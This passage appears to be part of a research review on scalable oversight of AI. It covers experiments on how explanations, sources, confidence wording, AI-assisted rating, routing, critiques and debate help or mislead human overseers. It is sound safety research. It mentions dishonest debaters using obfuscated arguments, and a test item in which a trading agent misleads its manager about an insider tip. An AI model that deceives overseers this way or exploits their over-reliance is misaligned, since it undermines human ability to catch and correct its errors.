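An explanation can convince an overseer without giving her anything to check, but a link to a reliable source lets her compare the answer with something the model did not write. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions on obscure facts, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an AI's answer, which was right half the time. Participants saw some answers alone, some with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links and some with both.

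The last two columns below are calculated from the rates in the first two. They show overall accuracy with an AI that is right 50 or 90 per cent of the time, assuming people would behave the same way with both.

| Material | Right answers accepted | AI errors caught | Overall accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Overall accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
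| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only when they had sources. They performed badly without sources because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a test group could answer correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

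When people saw an explanation as well as the sources, they accepted a few more right answers but caught only 23 per cent of errors, compared with 32 per cent with sources alone. For overall accuracy, sources alone would be the better choice only if the AI were right less than about 57 per cent of the time. An overseer whose main job is to catch errors might still do better without the explanation, however accurate the AI is.

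Participants preferred to have both an explanation and sources. They rated the justification for wrong answers at 5.4 out of 7 when it included both, and at 3.9 when it included only sources. This is stronger evidence than the narrow vote among reasoning formats that people don't always prefer the most useful material, because it comes from many more people and the version they preferred led them to miss more errors.

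Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link, and only 45 clicked on at least one for all four of the questions that had links. People who clicked caught 37 per cent of the AI's errors, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but did not click. People who click may be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Those who clicked also took longer, an average of 2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.1 minutes for those who did not.

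Even the participants who clicked the links accepted 63 per cent of the wrong answers, although the links led to real and mostly accurate pages. Some may not have found the relevant passage, because each link led to a whole web page. A precise quotation would make the answer easier to check, which is the reasoning behind giving raters evidence without any argument from the model. Sources can also mislead people who never open them. Several participants wrote that the presence of links made an answer more credible, so links to irrelevant or invented pages could increase over-reliance, though Kim and colleagues did not test such links.

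Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People accepted 70 per cent of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 per cent of those with consistent ones. Contradictions thus helped some people notice errors, as Si and colleagues had also found. But there were only three contradictory explanations, and they arose by chance, so other features of those questions may also have contributed to the difference. People still accepted most of the answers with contradictory explanations, even though each explanation contained the evidence against its answer.

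In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. These participants clicked on sources 64 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent in the online experiment. The tasks differed, but being observed may also have made people more diligent. If so, experiments with an observer present will overestimate how much an overseer checks when working alone.

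### Statements of uncertainty

An explanation could also show the overseer how likely the model is to be wrong. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people's ratings did. Wording strongly affected participants, who were less confident when an explanation began with a statement that the model was not sure, whichever model had written the explanation.

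The researchers estimated the effect of matching the explanations' wording to the model's internal probability. They had already shown different people sure, somewhat sure and unsure versions, so they kept only the judgements in which the wording matched. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the true accuracy of the answers, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had read ordinary explanations. This is a simulation, because no participant saw a whole series of answers with matching wording. Someone who did might learn to trust the wording and gain more from it, or might stop noticing it.

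Better-matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations had the same problem. An overseer who only has to accept or reject answers has an easier task, because she can reject a doubtful answer or send it to a specialist without knowing the right one.

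Wording that does not match the model's reliability can make people less critical. Park and colleagues rewrote explanations in hedged, neutral and confident tones without changing the reasoning. People reported an error in 50 per cent of cases with the hedged tone, 47 per cent with the neutral one and 41 per cent with the confident one. These averages seem to include sound explanations, because the rates for flawed ones alone average about 58 per cent. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, rather than less able to recognise them. The drop was largest for missing steps, the fault people already found hardest to notice.

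Numerical scores also have limits. Palod and colleagues cite earlier work by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy in which showing people the AI's confidence improved their calibration but not the accuracy of their decisions. A score is also useful only to the extent that it separates right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the model's internal probability was higher for the right answer in about three out of four pairs, so an overseer who followed it perfectly would still have trusted the wrong answer more in about a quarter of them.

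## Experiments in which AI helps people rate AI output

In most of the experiments so far, people judged an AI's answer using an explanation of that answer. A developer who needs ratings of a model's output can also have a second AI check it. Human raters can then see all or only part of the second AI's work, and a routing rule can send them only the cases they are likely to judge better than that AI does.

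Three linked studies tested these choices. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied a single fact-checking task at Google DeepMind. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on questions from nine datasets, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested them on eight sets of safety-relevant questions. Rishub Jain co-led the first study and directed the other two, which also share several other researchers, so agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be.

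### Sending people the cases the AI is unsure about

Jain and colleagues collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might be a claim that certain nutrients fertilise algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

They then trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check such sentences. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what these implied about each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave this verdict, so it could range from 50 to 100 per cent.

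The AI judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly. Without AI help, individual crowd workers were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and their majority vote was right on 80.6 per cent of the sentences. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the crowd was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI only 60.5 per cent. Using the crowd's verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

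The gain from such a rule is the share of cases it sends to people, multiplied by their advantage over the AI on those cases. Here it was 14.6 per cent times 10.8 points, or 1.6 points. Sending people more cases would eventually reduce the gain, because the AI did better than people when its confidence was high. Jain and colleagues chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result. This may have inflated the result slightly, although other thresholds below 74 per cent also beat the AI alone.

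Routing by confidence does not catch errors the AI makes confidently. About 125 of the AI's 236 errors were in sentences above the confidence threshold, which raters would never see under this rule. Even if raters had judged all 280 sentences below the threshold correctly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5 per cent.

### Evidence without a verdict

The AI might still help people judge the sentences it was unsure about, even though it was less accurate on them than people were. To test this, Jain and colleagues divided crowd workers into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's work. The table shows accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for five of the ten groups.

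| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

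The figure of about 45 per cent can be calculated from the other two in its row. In one place the paper also gives 69.3 per cent for raters without help, but only 67.3 per cent is consistent with the breakdown by whether the AI was right.

Search results with quotations were the only display that helped people when the AI's verdict was right without measurably harming them when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that the AI sometimes found useful passages but drew the wrong conclusion from them. In such cases, a rater who saw only the passages could still reach the right answer. This fits Kim and colleagues' earlier finding that people caught more errors with sources alone than with sources and an explanation.

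Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts to the quotations raised accuracy by almost 7 points where the AI was right, but lowered it by about 19 where the AI was wrong. It therefore raises overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 74 per cent of the time. The AI was right on 60.5 per cent of the low-confidence sentences. Routing affects which display is best because it removes from human review the cases in which following the AI would usually be correct. Some of the fuller displays did better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident, but the AI alone did better still on those sentences.

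Other combinations caused over-reliance too. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and a confidence score, but no reasons, did worse than raters without help. Raters who saw only the verdict also did worse, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. These displays included a warning that the verdict could be wrong, but this was not enough to prevent over-reliance.

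The overall advantage of quotations is less certain than its prominence in the paper suggests. The comparison with unaided raters gave a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine such comparisons. If no display had any effect, at least one of nine independent comparisons would give a result this strong about one time in five. Quotations did significantly better than only two of the other eight displays. The evidence that showing the reasoning and verdicts together does harm is stronger, with a p-value below 0.001.

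Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80 per cent of their ratings were correct. Without AI help, these raters were 67.1 per cent accurate on the sentences the AI had misjudged, compared with 61.4 per cent for raters without a bonus. But the bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the display with reasoning and verdicts, although a bonus had reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments. One possible reason is that trying harder may not help a rater tell whether a plausible account of several web pages is wrong.

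Raters were slower with every display than without help, and those who saw only search results took longest. On a fixed budget, a developer who shows raters quotations therefore gets more accurate ratings but fewer of them.

### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues got their best result, an overall accuracy of 91.3 per cent, by routing low-confidence sentences to raters who had search results and quotations. The AI alone was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and routing to unassisted raters reached 89.3 per cent. However, the researchers collected the assisted ratings later and let people from the earlier experiments take part again, so practice may explain some of the two-point gain over unassisted routing.

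In a later round of experiments, raters without help were right on 82.7 per cent of all the sentences, up from 75.1 per cent at the start. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they had improved from 67.3 to 74.1 per cent. Routing those sentences to practised raters gave an overall accuracy of 90.3 per cent without help and 90.5 per cent with quotations, so the benefit of quotations had almost disappeared.

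The fullest display, with the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, made practised raters less accurate on the low-confidence sentences. They were right 70.0 per cent of the time with it and 74.1 per cent without it. Novices' gains from this display when the AI was right had made up for their losses when it was wrong. Practised raters were right more often on their own, so they had more correct judgements to abandon when the AI was wrong.

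The researchers did not assign people to practise, so the improvement may not be due to learning alone. Some raters had also gained experience from other teams' fact-checking tasks, and those who came back may have been better than those who did not. Whatever the cause, a display that helps new raters may not help the same workforce a few months later, and the employer would find out only by continuing to test some raters without it.

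### Three candidate answers

A display could also list several possible answers instead of one, so that raters have to compare them. Shi and colleagues tested this on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions asked whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, others whether an AI's message was deceptive, and others which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and models made many mistakes. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowd workers. Three workers answered each question in each condition, and the researchers used their most common answer.

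In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence in them to discourage raters from defaulting to its top-ranked answer.

On questions that Sonnet answered correctly when it worked alone, the candidates raised human accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. On questions it got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent, a loss of 16.1 points. If p is Sonnet's accuracy, the net change in points is

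7.3·p − 16.1·(1 − p).

Sonnet was right on 65.3 per cent of the questions, so the candidates gained 4.8 points and lost 5.6. The net loss of 0.8 points matches the observed fall in overall human accuracy, from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. The gain and the loss would cancel out if Sonnet were right on about 69 per cent of the questions (16.1 ÷ (7.3 + 16.1)).

The candidates made almost no difference to overall accuracy. But the number of questions per 1,000 that people got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 127 to 71. If raters reacted the same way to a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, the candidates would raise overall human accuracy by 5 points, but raters would still correct 44 per cent fewer of the model's errors.

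When Sonnet favoured a wrong candidate, raters seldom picked the right one. In cases where the right candidate was on the list and raters picked a listed answer, they chose it 11 per cent of the time on the deception questions and 16 per cent on the questions about users' preferences. Xu and colleagues had earlier found that raters shown two candidates anchored on the first. Shuffling the candidates should have removed any advantage of coming first, so the reasons given for the wrong answer probably persuaded raters as well.

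In one deception question, a trading agent had bought shares after an insider tip. Its report to its manager mentioned the tip but denied acting directly on it. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive because it disclosed the tip's role, and all three raters without help answered "no". The candidate answers included "yes", on the grounds that the agent was obscuring the real basis for the trade, and "no", on the grounds that it had partly disclosed that basis. All three raters who saw these candidate answers chose "yes", but they were less confident than the raters without help.

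In Xu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, seeing the AI's candidate answers did not make raters less accurate when the AI was wrong. Raters saw the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to questions on which its confidence was low. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent on 122 test questions. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 where it was wrong, and only the larger gain was statistically significant. Because accuracy did not fall where the AI was wrong, this difference is better described as a failure to help raters catch errors than as over-reliance, which is the researchers' interpretation. Accuracy also had less room to fall than in Shi and colleagues' experiment, since raters without help answered only about 19 per cent of the questions correctly when the AI was wrong.

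### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons between conditions are observational. They ran each condition as a separate study on Prolific, a recruitment site, and have no records of assigning people at random, so the groups could have differed in skill or effort. On the household robot tasks, only 11 people supplied all the ratings made without AI help, about 175 each, while 21 people rated with the three candidates. Accuracy on detailed unsafe plans was 89.7 per cent without help and 81.2 per cent with the candidates, but a few people's habits could explain some of this gap.

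Two mistakes in handling the data had at first distorted the results:

- Ratings from before the researchers built their platform counted as unassisted, which gave some questions about seven unassisted ratings and only about three assisted ones. The most common answer from a larger group is more accurate, so assistance looked worse than it was.
- Software that read the answers to one set of cultural questions discarded 25.8 per cent of the unassisted ratings because of their format, but almost none from one of the assisted groups. This created most of that group's apparent advantage.

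The researchers corrected both problems before calculating the figures given here. Either problem would have been easy to miss in a study that published only the final percentages.

Another difficulty is that the advice raters saw differed from the answers Sonnet gave when it worked alone. On two of the datasets, Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it generated candidates. That may be one reason the candidates reduced human accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions that usually required a search. The 69 per cent break-even point describes how human answers related to Sonnet's performance, and should not be treated as a fixed property of human behaviour.

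Errors in the answer key could also exaggerate the harm. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets whose keys were at least 90 per cent accurate. If 5 per cent of the key's answers were wrong and Sonnet had answered those cases correctly, about one in seven of the answers marked as Sonnet's errors would actually be right. Raters whom the candidates persuaded to accept those answers would be wrongly counted as over-relying on Sonnet. The researchers found one such case, in which raters contradicted the key by calling an agent's behaviour suspicious, and the transcript did show the agent leaking data.

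These problems make the size of the loss uncertain, but accuracy probably did fall. Jain and colleagues also found that people became less accurate when they saw a wrong verdict with reasons. Their comparison is stronger because they drew all ten groups from one pool and ran the conditions at the same time.

### Dividing a question into smaller ones

An AI can divide a question into smaller ones, answer those it is confident about, and leave the rest to a human rater. In principle, this directs the rater's effort to the parts where the AI needs help.

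In Xu and colleagues' version, GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine parts on average. Raters answered the parts on which the model's confidence was below 80 per cent and could override its answers to the others. The model then combined the answers to the parts into a final answer. The table compares these final answers with the majority answers of raters working alone, on the 122 low-confidence test questions.

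| Type of question | Questions | Correct without help | Correct with subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that require a web search | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Understanding a long text | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Deception, from three datasets | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| Mixed reasoning | 46 | 13 | 12 |

By these counts, overall accuracy fell from 35 to 30 per cent, although Xu and colleagues describe the method as improving it. The improvements they highlight do appear in the data, but each rests on only two to four questions. The failure on deception is more informative. The questions were multiple-choice, so even guessing should have got some of them right. The model had split the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, into parts, none of which covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so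 raters could answer every part well without it affecting their judgement on that question.

Shi and colleagues revised the method so that the model, Gemini 3 Flash, had to state the purpose of the whole task and explain how each part served it. Raters reviewed the final answer. With this version, raters no longer failed on deception. On one set of questions about lying, their accuracy was 48.0 per cent with the subtasks and 46.9 per cent without help. On a set about sabotage by AI agents, it was 72 per cent with the subtasks and about 61 per cent without help.

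Across all the questions, the revised method raised human accuracy from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions that Gemini got right when working alone and fell by 14.4 points on those it got wrong. With effects of that size, the method improves overall accuracy only if Gemini is right more than about 56 per cent of the time. Gemini was right 63.4 per cent of the time, so overall accuracy rose even though raters corrected about 40 per cent fewer of its errors. The two kinds of assistance had different overall results but reduced error-catching by a similar amount. These results do not show which method is better, because the researchers tested each with a different model.

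Raters also had less to do than the method's description suggests. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the parts in advance, and 86.5 per cent of sessions contained no blanks, so raters were mostly reviewing a chain of the model's answers. For one factual question, raters had to name a Danish film director whose birth year was a given number of years after two other people's. Gemini's final answer was right, but the three raters with AI help did not see it. They saw different partial answers, each built around a different person, and each rater named a different wrong director. One of the three raters working without help found the right one.

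### Why routing gained less on other tasks

Xu and colleagues also combined human and AI answers by comparing confidence, as did Shi and colleagues. The table gives their results on test questions for raters without AI help, along with the results from the fact-checking study. Perfect routing means choosing the right answer whenever either the people or the AI had it.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues, with Sonnet |
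|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,918 | 952 | 3,163 |
| People alone | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
| Best routing rule | 89.3% | 69.3% | 68.0% |
| Perfect routing | Not reported | About 78% | 79.1% |

In the study by Xu and colleagues, the gain of 0.4 points amounts to about four questions, far too few to distinguish from chance. Their best rules still used the AI's answer to at least nine questions in ten. The underlying problem was that people were no more accurate than the AI on the questions where it was unsure. The majority of raters was right on 35.2 per cent of these questions and the AI on 37.7 per cent, so sending them to people gains nothing, however well a rule picks them out.

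In Shi and colleagues' study, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 per cent of all the questions. People also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. But it was hard to know when to choose the human answer. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and source of human ratings. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, it scored on average 0.3 points below either the people or the AI, whichever did better.

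The 1.0-point gain in the table pools all the datasets and is equally modest compared with the 12 points available from perfect routing. Sonnet's stated confidence identified errors only moderately well. When the researchers paired one of its right answers with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence in 73 per cent of pairs. Rescaling the confidence scores to match the model's actual accuracy improved calibration, but did not make it much easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

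The failures were concentrated in the safety tasks. The researchers compared a rule based on how consistently the model answered with two that had another model read the question and decide who should answer it. On the questions about unsafe robot tasks, lying and sabotage, all three rules missed the same cases, about 59 per cent of those in which people could have corrected the AI. On the other datasets, the share missed by all three was no more than about 4 per cent. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts. The consistency rule treated this as high confidence, so it overlooked 39 correct human refusals.

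Assistance and routing can also work against each other. In the trading agent example, Sonnet's low confidence would have led the router to use the human answer. Raters without help had the right answer, but those who had seen Sonnet's candidates repeated its mistake, so the router would have switched to an answer that was also wrong. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by showing quotations, but neither later study tested a display that gave evidence without the AI's answer. The case for evidence-only assistance in this line of work therefore rests on one fact-checking task and on raters with little practice so far.

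### From crowd workers to experts

All three studies recruited lay people online, many with no special knowledge of the subject they were judging. The results should apply most directly to paid raters who work quickly across varied topics, including some outside their expertise. They are a less certain guide to a security engineer reviewing an agent's work or a committee deciding whether to release a model.

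Experts would probably judge more of the AI's errors correctly on their own, so a persuasive wrong verdict could turn more of their correct judgements into wrong ones. But they might also recognise more of these verdicts as wrong. The closest evidence in these studies comes from the practised fact-checkers, who became less accurate with the fullest display, but a few sessions of practice are not equivalent to professional training. Knowledge does not fully protect experts either, as shown by the hospital clinicians who followed a biased model.

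The fact-checking study could not have measured the effect on its own experts, because their labels defined the right answers. Testing experts would require a more reliable standard, such as deliberately planted errors or facts that came to light later, but many important oversight decisions have neither.

Crowd workers are useful for studying what people do when they cannot solve a problem themselves. On graduate-level science questions, Xu and colleagues' raters were right 44.3 per cent of the time and the AI 68.2 per cent. A specialist reviewing an AI more capable than she is would face a similar gap. Unlike most crowd workers, however, she may know which experiment to repeat or which line of code to run. Experiments with lay people may therefore overstate how much experts would rely on the AI's account when they have the time and tools to test it.

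## Experiments with AI critiques, debates and persuasive answers

A second AI can also look for faults in an answer, or debate the AI that gave it while a person judges. Unlike most explanations in earlier experiments, which supported an answer, these arguments could expose an error that a supporting argument hides. But they take time to read and may themselves be wrong.

### Critiques

The case for critiques is that a flaw is often easier to confirm than to find. A programmer might read 300 lines of code for an hour without noticing that one line skips the last item in a list. If a critic points to the line, she can confirm the error in a minute. If the critique is vague, such as a warning that the code may mishandle unusual inputs, she still has to search for the error.

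Two teams at OpenAI tested critiques before 2025, on models that are now old. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws, and the critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries written to be misleading. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the results suggested that models could detect some flaws they did not mention.

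In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. For naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases, and it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic reported fewer of these false bugs than the critic alone and caught about as many real ones. Jain and colleagues point out that the contractors and critic together did not exceed the AI's own performance. This is true of the number of bugs caught, but the contractors still made the critic more useful by removing some of its false alarms.

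False alarms take up more of an overseer's time as the AI under review improves. Suppose that a critic objects to 80 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones, and that the overseer needs five minutes to check each objection and always recognises a real error.

| Accuracy of the AI under review | Real errors flagged per 1,000 answers | False alarms per 1,000 answers | Checking time per error found |
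|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 180 | 16 minutes |
| 98% | 16 | 196 | 66 minutes |

The critic is equally good in both rows, but the overseer spends four times as long on each error she finds. If she responds by checking less carefully, she will also miss some real errors.

Counting the flaws a critic finds also doesn't measure whether the critic improves raters' decisions. Almost any long answer has flaws, so a critic can find more of them without helping a rater decide whether the answer is good enough to accept.

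### The case for debate

A critique can be wrong, so the overseer may want to hear a reply to it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a contest in which two equally capable AIs argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Training would reward the winner. The proposal encourages honesty only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

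Debate is appealing in theory because the judge need not check a whole argument. Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is false. If the opponent can say which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on, ten rounds narrow the dispute to a single step, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In complexity theory, a judge with limited computing power can verify answers to problems in the class NP by herself, but with two perfect debaters she could in principle decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger and includes many questions about which player can win a game.

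Debate fails if the honest debater cannot find the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem of obfuscated arguments in a 2020 report on debates between people. A dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but cannot tell which one. If the honest debater has to guess which half of the remaining argument contains the error in each of ten rounds, they will reach the false step about once in 1,000 attempts. The judge cannot simply side with a debater who says there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that was sound.

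Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have published two theoretical replies. Their doubly-efficient debate (2023) applies to reasoning that can be written as a step-by-step calculation. An honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent with far more. Their prover-estimator debate (2025) deals with arguments whose error is hard to locate. One AI breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true.

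Probabilities help because they let the estimator doubt a conclusion without identifying the false step. If each of 1,000 independent steps has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance of being right. The proof assumes stability, which means roughly that very small changes in these probabilities do not change the conclusion much. Some important arguments may not meet this assumption.

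These proofs mostly treat the judge as an algorithm that occasionally asks a person for a reliable answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the person the verifier and allows for her mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If those rates were 20 and 10 per cent, a false claim would survive one round at most 30 per cent of the time and three independent rounds at most 2.7 per cent of the time. The extra rounds would give much less protection if the same misunderstanding affected her judgement in each one.

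### Human judges before 2025

Early experiments with human judges used people as the debaters, because language models were not yet good enough. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers argued for a right and a wrong answer to questions on stories of about 5,000 words, with up to three quotations per argument. The judges, 194 crowd workers, had 90 seconds with the story, arguments and quotations.

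The workers were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments. They took a median of 54 seconds with quotations alone and 57 seconds with both, so most of them can't have read the arguments closely. Those who reported reading the arguments did no better than those who reported ignoring them.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), because neither writer had replied to the other in their earlier experiment. The 16 selected judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer. After the second round, they were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent. With quotations alone, the figures were 74.8 and 17.5 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, so the arguments gave no measurable benefit and may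 have done slight harm.

Debate worked better when judges could not see the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 members of a university debating team. The debaters had the full story and could reveal short quotations from it. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In both conditions, judges could ask questions and chose when to stop.

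| | Debates | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with human experts | 84% | 74% |
| Accuracy with GPT-4 as the expert | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds, human experts | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story revealed, human experts | 3.5% | 5.8% |

Debate's ten-point advantage with human experts was only just significant, and the two conditions did not run over the same months or with the same participants. The advantage also depends on how often the single adviser was wrong. Judges accepted 40 per cent of the wrong answers that human advisers argued for. Since the judges' overall accuracy was 74 per cent, they must have been right about 88 per cent of the time when the adviser was honest. If they behaved the same way with a more reliable adviser, they would be as accurate as judges of a debate once the adviser was right about 86 per cent of the time.

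In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that human judges who could not read the source were 88 per cent accurate when language models debated the answer, compared with 60 per cent in a baseline without debate. Selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasiveness helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one.

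### Debates with newer models

In these successful experiments, the judges began with no opinion about a fictional story. Overseers often already have opinions, and they may lack knowledge that they could not absorb from a few quotations. Two later studies with human judges tested debate under conditions closer to those overseers face.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had access to relevant sources. In some sessions two copies of the model debated, and in others a single copy acted as an adviser and argued for an assigned answer. The last two rows below combine the figures for advisers who agreed and disagreed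 with the judge.

| Material | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Single adviser, right | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser, wrong | 61% | 37% |

The single adviser moved people towards its answer by almost the same amount whether it was right or wrong. When a wrong adviser argued against a correct judgement, people kept that judgement only about half the time. People in every group became more accurate with debate, although its advantage over the single adviser was clear only among people with mainstream beliefs.

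If judges reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would be more accurate overall with the single adviser than with debate once the adviser was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. But they would still accept 63 per cent of its errors, whereas they chose the wrong side in only 30 per cent of debates. Debate is therefore most attractive where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

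Debate also improved calibration, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better. The score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for the single adviser. Someone who always said "50 per cent" would score 0.25, so people who had heard one adviser did worse than if they had given that answer every time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters had no hidden source text, so their advantage lay in knowledge and skill. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The table counts individual judges, each of whom judged one claim.

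| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Accuracy, before and after | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58% → 68% | 57% → 73% |

Most encouragingly, 19 of the 23 people who changed their minds after a debate moved to the right answer. The debate group's accuracy rose, but it started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and with 92 judges, the final 57.6 per cent is still within the margin of error of guessing. The results with a single adviser are more worrying, because people became much more confident in their answers while their accuracy fell slightly.

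These two studies provide evidence that debate can help judges who have prior beliefs, and that it can help when current models do the debating. They suggest smaller benefits than the experiments with hidden stories. Neither study used the kind of long technical argument that makes obfuscation possible. Carro and colleagues dropped participants who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, so their result applies to people who probably read the debate.

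A developer might let a weaker AI judge the debates to save human time. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the two AIs could concede points and change sides instead of defending fixed positions. Weaker AI judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 49.2 per cent for ordinary debate. The method assumes that both AIs are trying to find the truth, and if they agree on a wrong answer, the judge no longer sees an argument against it.

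### Does opposition add information, or only reading?

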